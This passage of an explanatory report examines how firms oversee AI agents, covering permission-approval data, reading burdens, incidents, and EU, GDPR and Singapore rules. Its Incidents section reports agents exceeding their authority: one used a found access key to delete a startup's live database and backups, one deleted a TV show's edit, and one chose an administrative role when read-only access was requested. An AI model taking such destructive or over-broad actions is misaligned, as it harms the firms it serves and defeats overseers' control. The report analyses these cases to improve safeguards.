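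To see how other companies use agents, the researchers examined 998,481 actions by agents that customers had built on Claude. Software engineering accounted for nearly half. Business intelligence, customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each made up a few per cent at most. Claude classified 73% of the actions as involving a person in some way and 0.8%, or about 8,000, as irreversible. The irreversible share would probably be higher in a purchasing department, where an agent's typical actions include emailing suppliers and placing orders.

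People were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Most managers would probably want more involvement in complex tasks than in simple ones. Anthropic says involvement falls because approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The records can't show whether someone checked the finished work later, so oversight of complex tasks may be better than the 67% figure suggests.

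### Why people reject plans and approve steps

Anthropic reported that by August 2026 users were approving 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but rejecting 39% of the plans it presented for approval. This is consistent with users supervising the plan more closely than the individual steps. A user who has agreed to a plan for reorganising a database has little reason to refuse the commands that carry it out. Another Anthropic analysis, of about 400,000 sessions, similarly found that people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about execution.

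The same contrast is also consistent with growing trust after hundreds of harmless commands, and with approval fatigue. Anthropic suspects that many users click through the prompts by reflex, though it acknowledges that most of the commands are probably routine.

Users may reject a plan because they found a mistake, because they want a different version, or because the plan made them realise they had asked for the wrong thing. Even so, a rejection rate of 39% shows that people don't approve everything an agent proposes. For the wholesaler, this is an argument for asking the buyer to approve one monthly purchasing plan that states its assumptions, instead of forty separate orders.

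An approval rate alone can't show over-reliance, because it doesn't identify which requests people rejected. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful, and two users each reject 30. Both have a 97% approval rate, but one could have rejected all 10 harmful requests and the other none.

| | First user | Second user |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests rejected | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Harmless requests rejected | 20 of 990 | 30 of 990 |
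| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

A user's approval rate doesn't show whether they catch harmful requests. If 1% of requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% and look more careless than a user who approves fewer, whether that user catches every harmful request or none. To tell such users apart, a firm needs to test them with requests it knows to be harmful, as in the experiment where testers stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands.

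The 97% also excludes actions for which users had turned the prompts off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. Many of these rules covered programs such as Python, through which an agent can do almost anything. 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed. A buyer in a purchasing department might similarly tick "always approve" for a supplier of packing tape and later find that the rule also covered a large order for machinery. A firm that reviews only its managers' approvals would miss these standing permissions, which can matter more than any single approval.

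Too many approval prompts can weaken control. Engineers at the software company Gusto were so tired of them that they were starting to bypass them entirely, so the company adopted auto mode, which uses an automated check. That check has blocked something in about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the check is useful, but the count includes any harmless actions it blocked.

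Anthropic also compared harm in actual use by having a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Seriously harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and flagged sessions can't show how common harm is in general. The difference is still in the same direction as in the experiment. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that the automated check is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but stresses that it still let some dangerous commands through.

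### More output than anyone can read

Supervising plans instead of steps takes less attention, but someone may still have to read the results. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reported that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) gives the figures by department and compares them with a 40-hour week.

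| Department | Hours to read one week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute, so the 43 hours in finance equal about 645,000 words a week. Nobody needs to read all of this, since much of it is presumably intermediate work. But a finance employee who compares each figure with its source will get through far fewer than 250 words a minute.

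If she sets aside eight hours a week, she can read about 19% of the output, and someone or something has to choose which 19%. When the agent chooses by writing a summary, it gains the kind of real authority that Foss describes. A firm can keep more control by setting the selection rule itself. For example, she might review every payment above a certain amount, every change of supplier and a random sample of the rest.

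Anthropic's employees have begun to automate this work too. Hochstein describes one agent that sorts other agents' requests and another that reviews an agent's output. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* that the share of employees' interactive sessions spent managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. By August 2026, agents were logging six hours of work for every hour employees worked.

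Agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in these sessions waiting for a person. Hochstein notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. It often doesn't matter. If the wholesaler's supplier accepts orders until 4 p.m., an order that waits for the buyer from 10 a.m. until 3 p.m. can still be placed on time. A company that sees this waiting as waste will be tempted to remove approvals anyway.

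Waiting is a problem when an urgent request sits behind trivial ones, and agents are poor at telling people which requests are urgent. One Anthropic engineer compared them to children who ask for help with a juice box as urgently as with a bleeding finger. An agent that escalates decisions should therefore state the deadline and the consequences of missing it, so that the buyer can deal with the late container before the packing tape.

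According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026), Claude writes about 90% of the code for Claude Code, and nobody on Anthropic's team still tries to keep a complete mental model of it. One change went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. InfoQ's *Anthropic Outlines its AI-Powered Code Review Process for Claude Code* (2026) describes how the team relies on automated tests, AI reviewers and human approval that depends on the risk of the change.

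The head of a large company doesn't know every detail of it either, but she can usually find an employee who does. That becomes harder if an agent did the work and nobody read it. In Sterz and colleagues' terms, an approver in that position has the power to stop a change but may lack the knowledge to see why she should.

The Korean summary *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) reports that employees deleted or reversed agent-written and human-written code at similar rates, which is a reassuring sign of quality. The study also found that 192 engineers who had adopted agents added much more code than 74 who hadn't. The researchers acknowledge that the engineers weren't assigned to agents at random. Deletions and reversals also reflect only the problems somebody noticed, so they become a less reliable measure of quality as people read less of the code.

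When the study appeared, the Guardian reported that Anthropic could list on the stock market as soon as November. Researchers quoted by the newspaper questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026). Anthropic had an interest in showing how much its agents produce, but less obvious reason to exaggerate how little of that output people can read. Few firms use agents as heavily as Anthropic does, so the reading times are better taken as a warning for managers who plan to expand their use of agents than as a description of an ordinary office.

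### What interviews add

Interviews can explain why people supervise an agent as they do, which can't be learned from click logs alone. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. 自由時報's *AI系統做得出來卻推不動，Anthropic 訪58家企業揭自動化卡關原因* (2026), a Taiwanese press report, adds that the companies were in the United States and that executives, department heads and ordinary staff took part anonymously. The interviews give examples of what can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often it does, because the companies were all Anthropic customers and not a random sample.

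At one company, an agent assessed applications against company policy and human reviewers then checked the results, which is a standard way to keep a human in the loop. The company later wanted each reviewer to handle twice as many cases, and planned to cut the number of extra reviewers it would hire the following year by more than 90%. The reviewers resisted. One manager asked how the company could motivate them to double their caseload even if they were able to, and the company considered giving them gift vouchers.

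Suppose a reviewer used to spend half an hour on each case and completed 16 in an eight-hour day. If she now has to complete 32, she has 15 minutes for each. She can judge each case as carefully as before if the agent's assessment saves her 15 minutes of reading. If it saves only five, she has to spend ten fewer minutes checking, and a reward for volume would encourage her to do so.

The reviewers may have objected only to the extra work, not out of concern for quality. Either way, a staffing plan determined how closely they could review each application. They would keep the formal authority to reject the agent's assessment, but could use it only if they had time to find a reason. A firm should measure how long a proper review takes with the agent's help before it cancels the hiring.

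Pressure to use AI can also affect people's willingness to disagree with it. Interviewees at five companies said their employer had dismissed staff who were unwilling to adopt AI. Refusing to use a tool is different from rejecting one of its recommendations, but an employee who has seen a sceptical colleague dismissed may not feel free to do either. Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes an Anthropic employee who described an "eternal pressure" to work as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

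Some companies keep tight control over what goes into use. An accountant used AI to write a program that checks whether employers' pension contributions reach the right investment funds, a task that had taken 80 hours and meant comparing records from dozens of systems. Colleagues liked the prototype, but the firm needed an outside contractor to build the official version, and months later nobody was using it. The delay kept an untested program away from pension records, but the 80-hour task continued. Nobody had found out how many mistakes the program would have made, so it is unclear whether the caution was worthwhile.

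The interviews were more informative about workloads than about over-reliance. People can describe a doubled caseload accurately because they experience it every day, but they are less able to report bad recommendations they accepted without realising they were bad.

### What managers report about themselves

Surveys reach more people than interviews but have the same difficulty. In IBM's survey of 1,667 executives, 75% said that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. This shows that formal controls slow agents down, but not whether the delays prevented any mistakes. An executive who never saw what the agent would have done may not know.

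Surveys are more useful for decisions that managers make deliberately, because managers at least know that they made them. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers and a fifth of its software-engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Hiring records are broadly consistent with their answers, as junior staff fell from 27% of the company's technical hires in early 2025 to 9% in 2026. However, the managers were estimating what they would have done without AI, at a company that had tripled in size within a year.

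People find it much harder to report influence they didn't notice, as Anthropic's trial with causal-inference analysts showed. A manager asked whether she reviews an agent's recommendations carefully will probably describe what she intends to do. She can't report the errors she missed, because she doesn't know about them.

Claims about productivity should be read with similar caution. In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who said they used Claude in 60% of their work and were 50% more productive. Later records also show output rising, but more code, contracts or purchase orders are useful only if they are sound. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, 57% of organisations said they used agents for workflows with several stages. Such adoption figures can also mislead, because a firm with one small agent counts the same as a firm with thousands.

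A firm surveying its own managers should ask about particular decisions. It could ask a buyer which recommendation she last rejected, what made her doubt it and which records she opened, and then compare her answers with the system's log. Only the comparison would reveal, for example, that a buyer who says she always checks the sales history opened it for just 3 of her last 50 orders.

### Incidents

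Incidents reveal when controls that people believed they had were missing or didn't work. They can't show how often agents fail, because nobody publishes a report when an agent works normally. The first accounts of a failure are also often incomplete.

In April 2026 a programming agent deleted the production database of a startup called PocketOS in nine seconds (Mallett, 2026, *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*). The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus, was scanning the company's code during a routine task when it found an access key and used it to delete the live database (Smith, 2026, *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*). The backups were lost too.

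A person watching the screen could hardly have understood the command and intervened within nine seconds. A required approval would have given someone the chance to refuse, though the experiment with paid testers suggests that person might well have clicked "approve". The people best placed to prevent the loss could have done so before the agent started. Someone had left a key to the live database in a place the agent could read, and someone had kept the backups where the agent could access them. They may never have thought of these as decisions about an AI agent.

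PocketOS had assigned the agent a routine task, but the key let it destroy the company's data, which was far more authority than anyone had formally granted. A firm that wants to know what its agent can do should check what the agent has access to as well as what it has been told to do. A purchasing agent told to stay below €5,000 can still spend €50,000 if it finds the password to an account with a higher limit.

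The agent apologised afterwards. Such a message is poor evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can write a convincing explanation without a reliable record of why it acted. The command log and the list of each key's permissions are more useful for an investigation.

A television production reportedly suffered a similar loss. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to the production server deleted a finished season and months of work. Whoever granted that access could have given the agent a copy to work on instead. If the account is right, nobody was supervising the agent, so nobody could stop it once it had begun.

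At Anthropic, an employee asked an agent for read-only access to billing records, and the agent chose a role that would have given full administrative control of the account. An automated check blocked the action because the role didn't match the request. A person approving the action would have needed to know what the role allowed, which its name may not have made clear. Anthropic selected this example to promote its product, so it provides little evidence of how often the check works. But comparing the action with the original request might have helped PocketOS, since a routine task seldom requires deleting a live database.

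Bad business decisions are harder to recognise as incidents than technical failures are. A missing database stops work at once, but poor results from a price set too low or an oversized order can be mistaken for a weak season. At Adobe, an agent builds and checks the web pages that show prices and promotions in more than 90 countries, and engineers review the finished changes. The engineers cannot tell from this review whether the company chose a sensible price, only whether the page shows it correctly.

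A law firm in Anthropic's interviews noticed a bad business decision because it changed people's work. The firm had asked a software developer to build a system for conflict-of-interest reviews, which check whether a new case would clash with an existing client's interests. In less than a week he built an agent that let lawyers request a review in ordinary language and then ran the checks. 自由時報 reports that the new process also moved complex cases from the lawyers to the staff who handle conflict reviews. The staff objected, and the firm shelved the agent and went back to the old process.

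The agent had in effect changed the firm's decision about who does the difficult work. The firm's managers could have prevented this by asking the conflict staff before the launch, but the agent took so little time to build that the managers may not have treated it as a reorganisation. The staff probably had no formal right to veto it, but they had real authority because the firm couldn't run the new process without them.

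Their objection doesn't show that the agent's reviews were worse. The old process may have been slower and no more accurate. The firm could also have kept the agent while sending complex cases back to the lawyers. The staff noticed the problem only because the extra work fell on them. If the agent had instead overlooked conflicts, the people harmed would have been clients, who had no part in the process and couldn't have stopped it.

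## Laws and company rules: which decisions stay with managers

An overlooked conflict of interest can harm a law firm's clients, but they have no say in which agent the firm uses. Laws on automated decisions exist partly to protect people in that position, so they regulate decisions about individuals more closely than decisions about stock. A firm has to follow these laws where they apply and write its own rules for everything else.

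### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act contains the most detailed requirements for human control. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider, which is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market, must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. The people who do so must be able to

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
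- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

These abilities must be "appropriate and proportionate", and the article doesn't require a person to approve every action. A system with a human on the loop can therefore comply. The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. There, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control.

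The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think that the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities. Before employers start using such a system at work, they must tell affected workers and their representatives.

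The two articles address the power to intervene and the knowledge needed to do so, two of the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues identify. They do less to ensure that reviewers are attentive and motivated. "Necessary support" could include enough time for a proper review, but neither article sets a minimum review time or stops a firm from paying managers for quick approvals.

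Both articles apply only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for listed areas such as employment, education and critical infrastructure. The wholesaler's stock-ordering agent falls outside both articles, however much it spends, because ordering garden chairs isn't a listed use. An agent that selects employees for dismissal falls within the employment category.

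*EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026) reports that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even if a person makes the final one. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that the same draft guidelines treat linked agents as one system when their combined actions serve a high-risk purpose. The wholesaler therefore couldn't avoid the rules by having one agent forecast the warehouse's workload and another rank its staff. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* confirms that the existing rules cover agents, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents preliminary.

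None of these high-risk duties applies yet. An EU amending law postponed them in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR limits on solely automated decisions | In force since 2018 |
| Duty to support staff's AI literacy | In force, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| Transparency when an AI system interacts with people | In force since 2 August 2026 |
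| Articles 14 and 26, for listed areas such as employment | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| Articles 14 and 26, for safety components of regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

The literacy duty also covers ordinary business agents, but it doesn't require firms to guarantee that any employee reaches a particular level. The transparency rule could affect a purchasing agent that emails a supplier's sales staff.

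The postponement will have effects well beyond 2027. A system already on the market when the duties start remains exempt until its design changes significantly, and so do further copies of the same model. A firm could install a staff-ranking tool in November 2027 and use it for years without meeting Articles 14 and 26. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The Act, as marked up by the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026), also lets member states protect workers more strongly, so employers have to check national law as well.

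### When a score counts as the decision

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already limits some of the decisions that the AI Act will cover later. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A firm may still make such a decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Where the firm relies on contract or consent, the person can give their own view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

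In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice made it harder for firms to avoid Article 22 by having a manager sign each decision. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would have been a gap in the applicant's legal protection, because the lender couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA wouldn't have counted as the decision-maker.

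That case involved two companies, so it is less clear how the ruling applies to an agent and a manager in the same firm. Guidance from European data protection authorities similarly requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision, and a token gesture is not enough. In 2023 a Dutch appeal court found that human involvement was little more than symbolic when Uber cut off drivers whom its software suspected of fraud.

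The Court of Justice set no percentage for "strongly". How often a manager rejects the ranking would be a poor test, since she may agree with a sound ranking after careful review. A record of what else she examined and why she reached her conclusion would be better evidence. Article 22 protects only individuals, so it doesn't cover a decision to drop a supplier that is a company, but it might cover a decision to drop a self-employed carpenter.

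### Singapore's rules for agents

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), is voluntary guidance for AI agents. Unlike the EU's high-risk rules, it also covers agents that only order stock. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent at scale. It advises firms to limit what an agent can access first, then require human approval at selected checkpoints, such as irreversible actions or payments above a set amount.

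IMDA also asks firms to audit regularly whether their human oversight still works. Articles 14 and 26 contain no explicit duty to test the people who oversee a system. The framework recommends training to maintain employees' basic skills, which addresses Bainbridge's concern that skills decline without practice.

IMDA also warns in its framework that errors can spread between agents. If one agent makes up an inventory figure, others may order far too much or too little. IMDA compiled the framework from the current practice of government agencies and companies, which makes its advice a sensible starting point but doesn't show that the measures work.

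### Whether an earlier approval covers a revised plan

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 of the AI Act specifies how long a manager's approval lasts, but the Act does regulate changes to the system itself. A "substantial modification" is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Raising an order from 100 units to 164 isn't one, because it changes only the plan. An agent whose accumulated notes gradually lead it to favour different suppliers is harder to classify. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that can't be traced can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements.

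Firms therefore have to decide for themselves which revisions an approval covers. A workable rule is that it covers a revision only while

- the supplier, product and purpose stay the same
- the quantity and cost stay within a stated range of the version the manager approved
- the assumptions she relied on still hold
- the approval hasn't expired.

The agent must measure any permitted change from the approved version. Suppose the buyer approves 164 units and lets the agent change the order by up to 10%. If the agent compares each revision with the previous one, ten increases of 5% would take the order to about 267 units without a new approval. If it compares each revision with the original 164, it has to ask her once the order exceeds 180.

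If a buyer approved an overseas supplier because it promised delivery in two weeks, a message that delivery will take five should cancel her approval, even if the order quantity stays the same. Agents often miss such implications, so the firm should store the most important assumptions, such as the delivery date, where ordinary software can check them. The software can also attach each approval to a numbered version of the plan and block any order outside the approved range.

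If an agent acts unless stopped, each revision should restart the waiting period. Otherwise, if the agent is due to place an order at 4 p.m. and changes it at 3.55 p.m., the buyer has only five minutes to object.

Plans that affect people need a stricter rule. Suppose a manager approves a list of six employees whose hours the firm will cut, and the agent replaces one name when new sales figures arrive. Nobody has considered the new employee's case, so the firm has probably made a solely automated decision about that person. A manager should have to make a new decision whenever the agent changes who is on such a list. Applying the same rule to every small order would only add to approval fatigue.

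### Assigning decision rights

A firm can decide how much authority to give an agent by looking at how large the loss could be, whether the firm can reverse the action, how much time there is and how the decision affects people.

The review test from the theory section can turn the size of loss into a spending limit. Suppose again that 5% of the agent's orders are wrong, and that the buyer corrects half of those and overrides 5% of the right ones. A review costs €40. If rejecting a right order costs a fifth of the loss (L) from a wrong one, review pays when

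0.05 × 0.5 × L > 40 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.2 × L,

which means when L is above about €2,600. If a mistaken order typically loses half its value, the buyer should review orders above roughly €5,200, close to the wholesaler's €5,000 limit. For a buyer who catches only 15% of mistakes, no order would be large enough to justify a review on these figures.

Reversible actions need less review in advance. If the wholesaler can cancel an order free of charge within 24 hours, the buyer can correct mistakes when she reads the daily summary. Urgency may also justify letting the agent act. If a container is late on Friday night and stock will run out on Sunday, waiting until Monday for the buyer would leave shelves empty. The firm can authorise the agent in advance to buy a few days' stock from an approved supplier.

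Decisions about someone's job should stay with a person even when little money is involved. The law may require it, and employees should be able to put their case to someone who can change the outcome.

The table applies these considerations to the wholesaler. The numbers are illustrative, and the firm would replace each job title with a person's name.

| Decision | Owner | Limit on the agent | Record | Route for override | Condition for stopping |
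|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small change to an order | Buyer | Acts and reports, within 10% of the approved quantity and €5,000 per supplier per week | Old and new quantities, forecast, trigger | Buyer edits or cancels the order in the purchasing system | Sales data missing, or forecast error above its limit for two weeks: return to the last approved plan |
| Larger change to an order | Buyer; purchasing manager above €50,000 | Acts only after approval | The same, plus assumptions, alternatives and the approver's reason | Owner changes or rejects it; agent resubmits only with new evidence | No answer by the deadline: keep the approved order and alert the owner's deputy |
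| Ending a supplier's contract | Head of purchasing | Supplies evidence; can't send notice | Delivery and quality data, the supplier's reply, reasons | Operations director reverses the decision before notice goes out | Supplier disputes the data: pause until someone has checked it |
| Cutting staff | Director responsible for the site | Forecasts workload by team; can't score or select individuals | Business case, alternatives, consultation with staff, reasons | Employee appeals to a senior manager who took no part in the decision | Legal review incomplete, or agent has ranked individuals: halt the process |

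The weekly total in the first row stops the agent from splitting a large purchase into small orders. The resubmission rule in the second row stops it from repeating a request until the buyer gives in.

Stopping an agent can cause harm. If the stock-ordering agent shut down, the wholesaler would place no orders and its shelves would empty. Staff should therefore be able to fall back on the last approved plan and carry it out by hand, which requires an up-to-date copy of the plan stored outside the agent's records.

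A stop button also works only on the firm's own agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of system: those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations share under agreed rules, and those that operate on the open internet. Once the wholesaler's agent has agreed an order with a supplier's agent, the buyer can cancel it only under the terms of the contract. The firm should negotiate those terms before it lets the two agents deal with each other.

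### An autonomy score for supply chains

A firm also needs to check whether an agent's behaviour still matches the authority it has. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose measuring this with a score from 0 to 1:

autonomy score = w₁ × (tasks the agent created ÷ all tasks) + w₂ × (1 − tasks needing consultation ÷ all tasks).

The firm chooses the weights w₁ and w₂, which add up to 1. With equal weights, an agent that created 30 of its 40 tasks and consulted someone on 10 scores 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.75.

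Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the beer distribution game, a simulation in which a retailer orders from a wholesaler, the wholesaler from a distributor and the distributor from a factory. In each run, they varied the instructions of one company's agent, from leaving the user in charge to acting alone. Higher scores went with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer. The effects for the factory and wholesaler were not statistically significant. They suggest allowing more autonomy near the factory and keeping more human control near the customer.

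The experiment doesn't support that advice, because the simulated user approved every request. Consulting it added no human judgement, so any difference in cost came from how the agents behaved under different instructions. The agents also supplied customers poorly, with retailers meeting an average of 29% of demand against a target of 95%. This was partly because retailers started with only 16 units and their first orders took at least four weeks to arrive.

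The score also depends on how the agent divides its work. Suppose the buyer gives it ten orders to prepare and it consults her about all ten. It scores 0. If it then adds four subtasks of its own to each order, such as checking the stock level, there are 50 tasks. It created 40 of them and consulted her on the other 10, so its score rises to 0.8, although she still approves every order.

The score also doesn't reflect how much is at stake. An agent that places 95 orders of €200 alone and asks about five orders of €20,000 completes 95% of its tasks without consultation, but those tasks account for only 16% of the money. The score is also the same whether the buyer checks a request carefully or approves it by reflex. Trumpler and colleagues say that it doesn't measure decision quality, and they intend it for monitoring changes over time. A firm would learn more about its managers' control from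 the share of spending they reviewed and the share of planted errors they caught.

### Responsibility when an agent errs

When an agent's mistake harms someone outside the firm, the firm will often be held responsible. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

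*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) cites a United Nations model law on contracts, which takes effect only where a country adopts it. The law makes the user of an automated system responsible for its transactions unless the other party knew, or should have realised, that the system was acting in an unintended way. The wholesaler might escape the contract if its agent ordered 4,000 chairs from a supplier that had always sold it 400 at a time, but an order for 600 would probably be binding.

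Reed and colleagues are more concerned with regulated activities such as financial services. If an AI system only recommends, they see no change in who is responsible, and they expect firms to use training and procedures to prevent rubber-stamping. If an agent also acts, the firm sets the goal but the agent chooses the means, which weakens the usual assumption that the responsible party could foresee and control the risk. The developer may know of a weakness in the model without knowing how the firm uses the model, and the firm may be unaware of the weakness.

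Under one proposal, the firm would remain primarily responsible, while developers and intermediaries would share responsibility according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. Microsoft funded the research, but the proposal would add to the duties of companies like Microsoft. Until such rules exist, a firm can require the vendor by contract to disclose known failures and give notice before changing the model.

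The same principle applies inside a firm. Suppose the agent places a €50,000 order because the IT department gave it an account without a spending limit, and the buyer learns of the order the next morning. She is formally responsible for purchasing decisions, but the IT department controlled the account, so blaming her would not fix the missing spending limit.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

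In 2022 Ben Green published a study of 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He argued that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies expect, so the policies make flawed systems look safe enough to adopt. He also argued that they let agencies and vendors shift blame to the employee who was nominally in control. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this employee a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

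Green proposed replacing this approach with institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

The AI Act partly addresses Green's objection. A provider can't escape the high-risk rules by adding a human reviewer, and must meet separate requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality, in addition to the oversight requirement. Article 26 also makes the employer responsible for giving overseers the authority and support they need, so a firm that gave a buyer three minutes for each high-risk decision might be in breach. The objection applies more strongly to the GDPR, because genuine human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22. This gives firms a reason to add a reviewer whether or not she improves the decision, although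 the SCHUFA ruling limits how much a nominal reviewer will help them.

Green's claim about human ability is also too broad for business decisions. The car-parts merchants' overrides on growing products and the players' results in the stock-ordering game suggest that people can improve decisions when they have relevant information and time to use it. But the same evidence supports Green's demand that an organisation show these conditions are in place before relying on a reviewer.

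Green's proposal also allows human involvement that makes a decision more legitimate. An employee facing dismissal could still explain her circumstances to a manager and ask for reasons, but the firm couldn't present that conversation as proof that the agent is safe.

Companies have no exact equivalent of public review. A board could approve an agent that spends the firm's own money, since the firm bears most of any loss. Managers have weaker reasons to look for mistakes in agents that affect staff, so employees' representatives should see the evidence too.

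### Requirements with evidence behind them

Few official requirements meet Green's standard. The best evidence is for technical limits on what an agent can do. In Anthropic's experiment, an automated check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did, and narrower access would have protected PocketOS's database. This evidence concerns actions that software can recognise or block, so it has little bearing on a plausible order based on a bad forecast.

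Some evidence modestly supports requiring competent overseers: advanced programmers fixed more silent defects than beginners, though both groups were very small. There is less evidence for requiring overseers to be aware of automation bias. A manager can know that people tend to over-rely on AI and still not notice when she is doing it. In Anthropic's trial, most of the analysts didn't mention the agent when they explained their choices, even though they were experts in judging causes.

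The two-person rule for biometric identification has a clear rationale, but its effectiveness depends on the reviewers working independently. Two independent reviewers who each caught 41% of errors, as the managers reviewing documents did, would together catch 65%. They would catch fewer if both found the same errors hard to spot, or if each relied on the other to catch them.

Approval at IMDA's selected checkpoints is more promising than approval of every step, because it leaves managers more time for each decision. But the experiments with dangerous commands involved frequent requests, so they don't show how well people handle rare ones. Regular audits with planted errors would help test this.

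A firm needs logs for such audits, although logs alone don't improve a decision. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for many business plans. A wholesaler that wants to compare this summer's garden-furniture orders with last summer's has to keep its records for well over a year.
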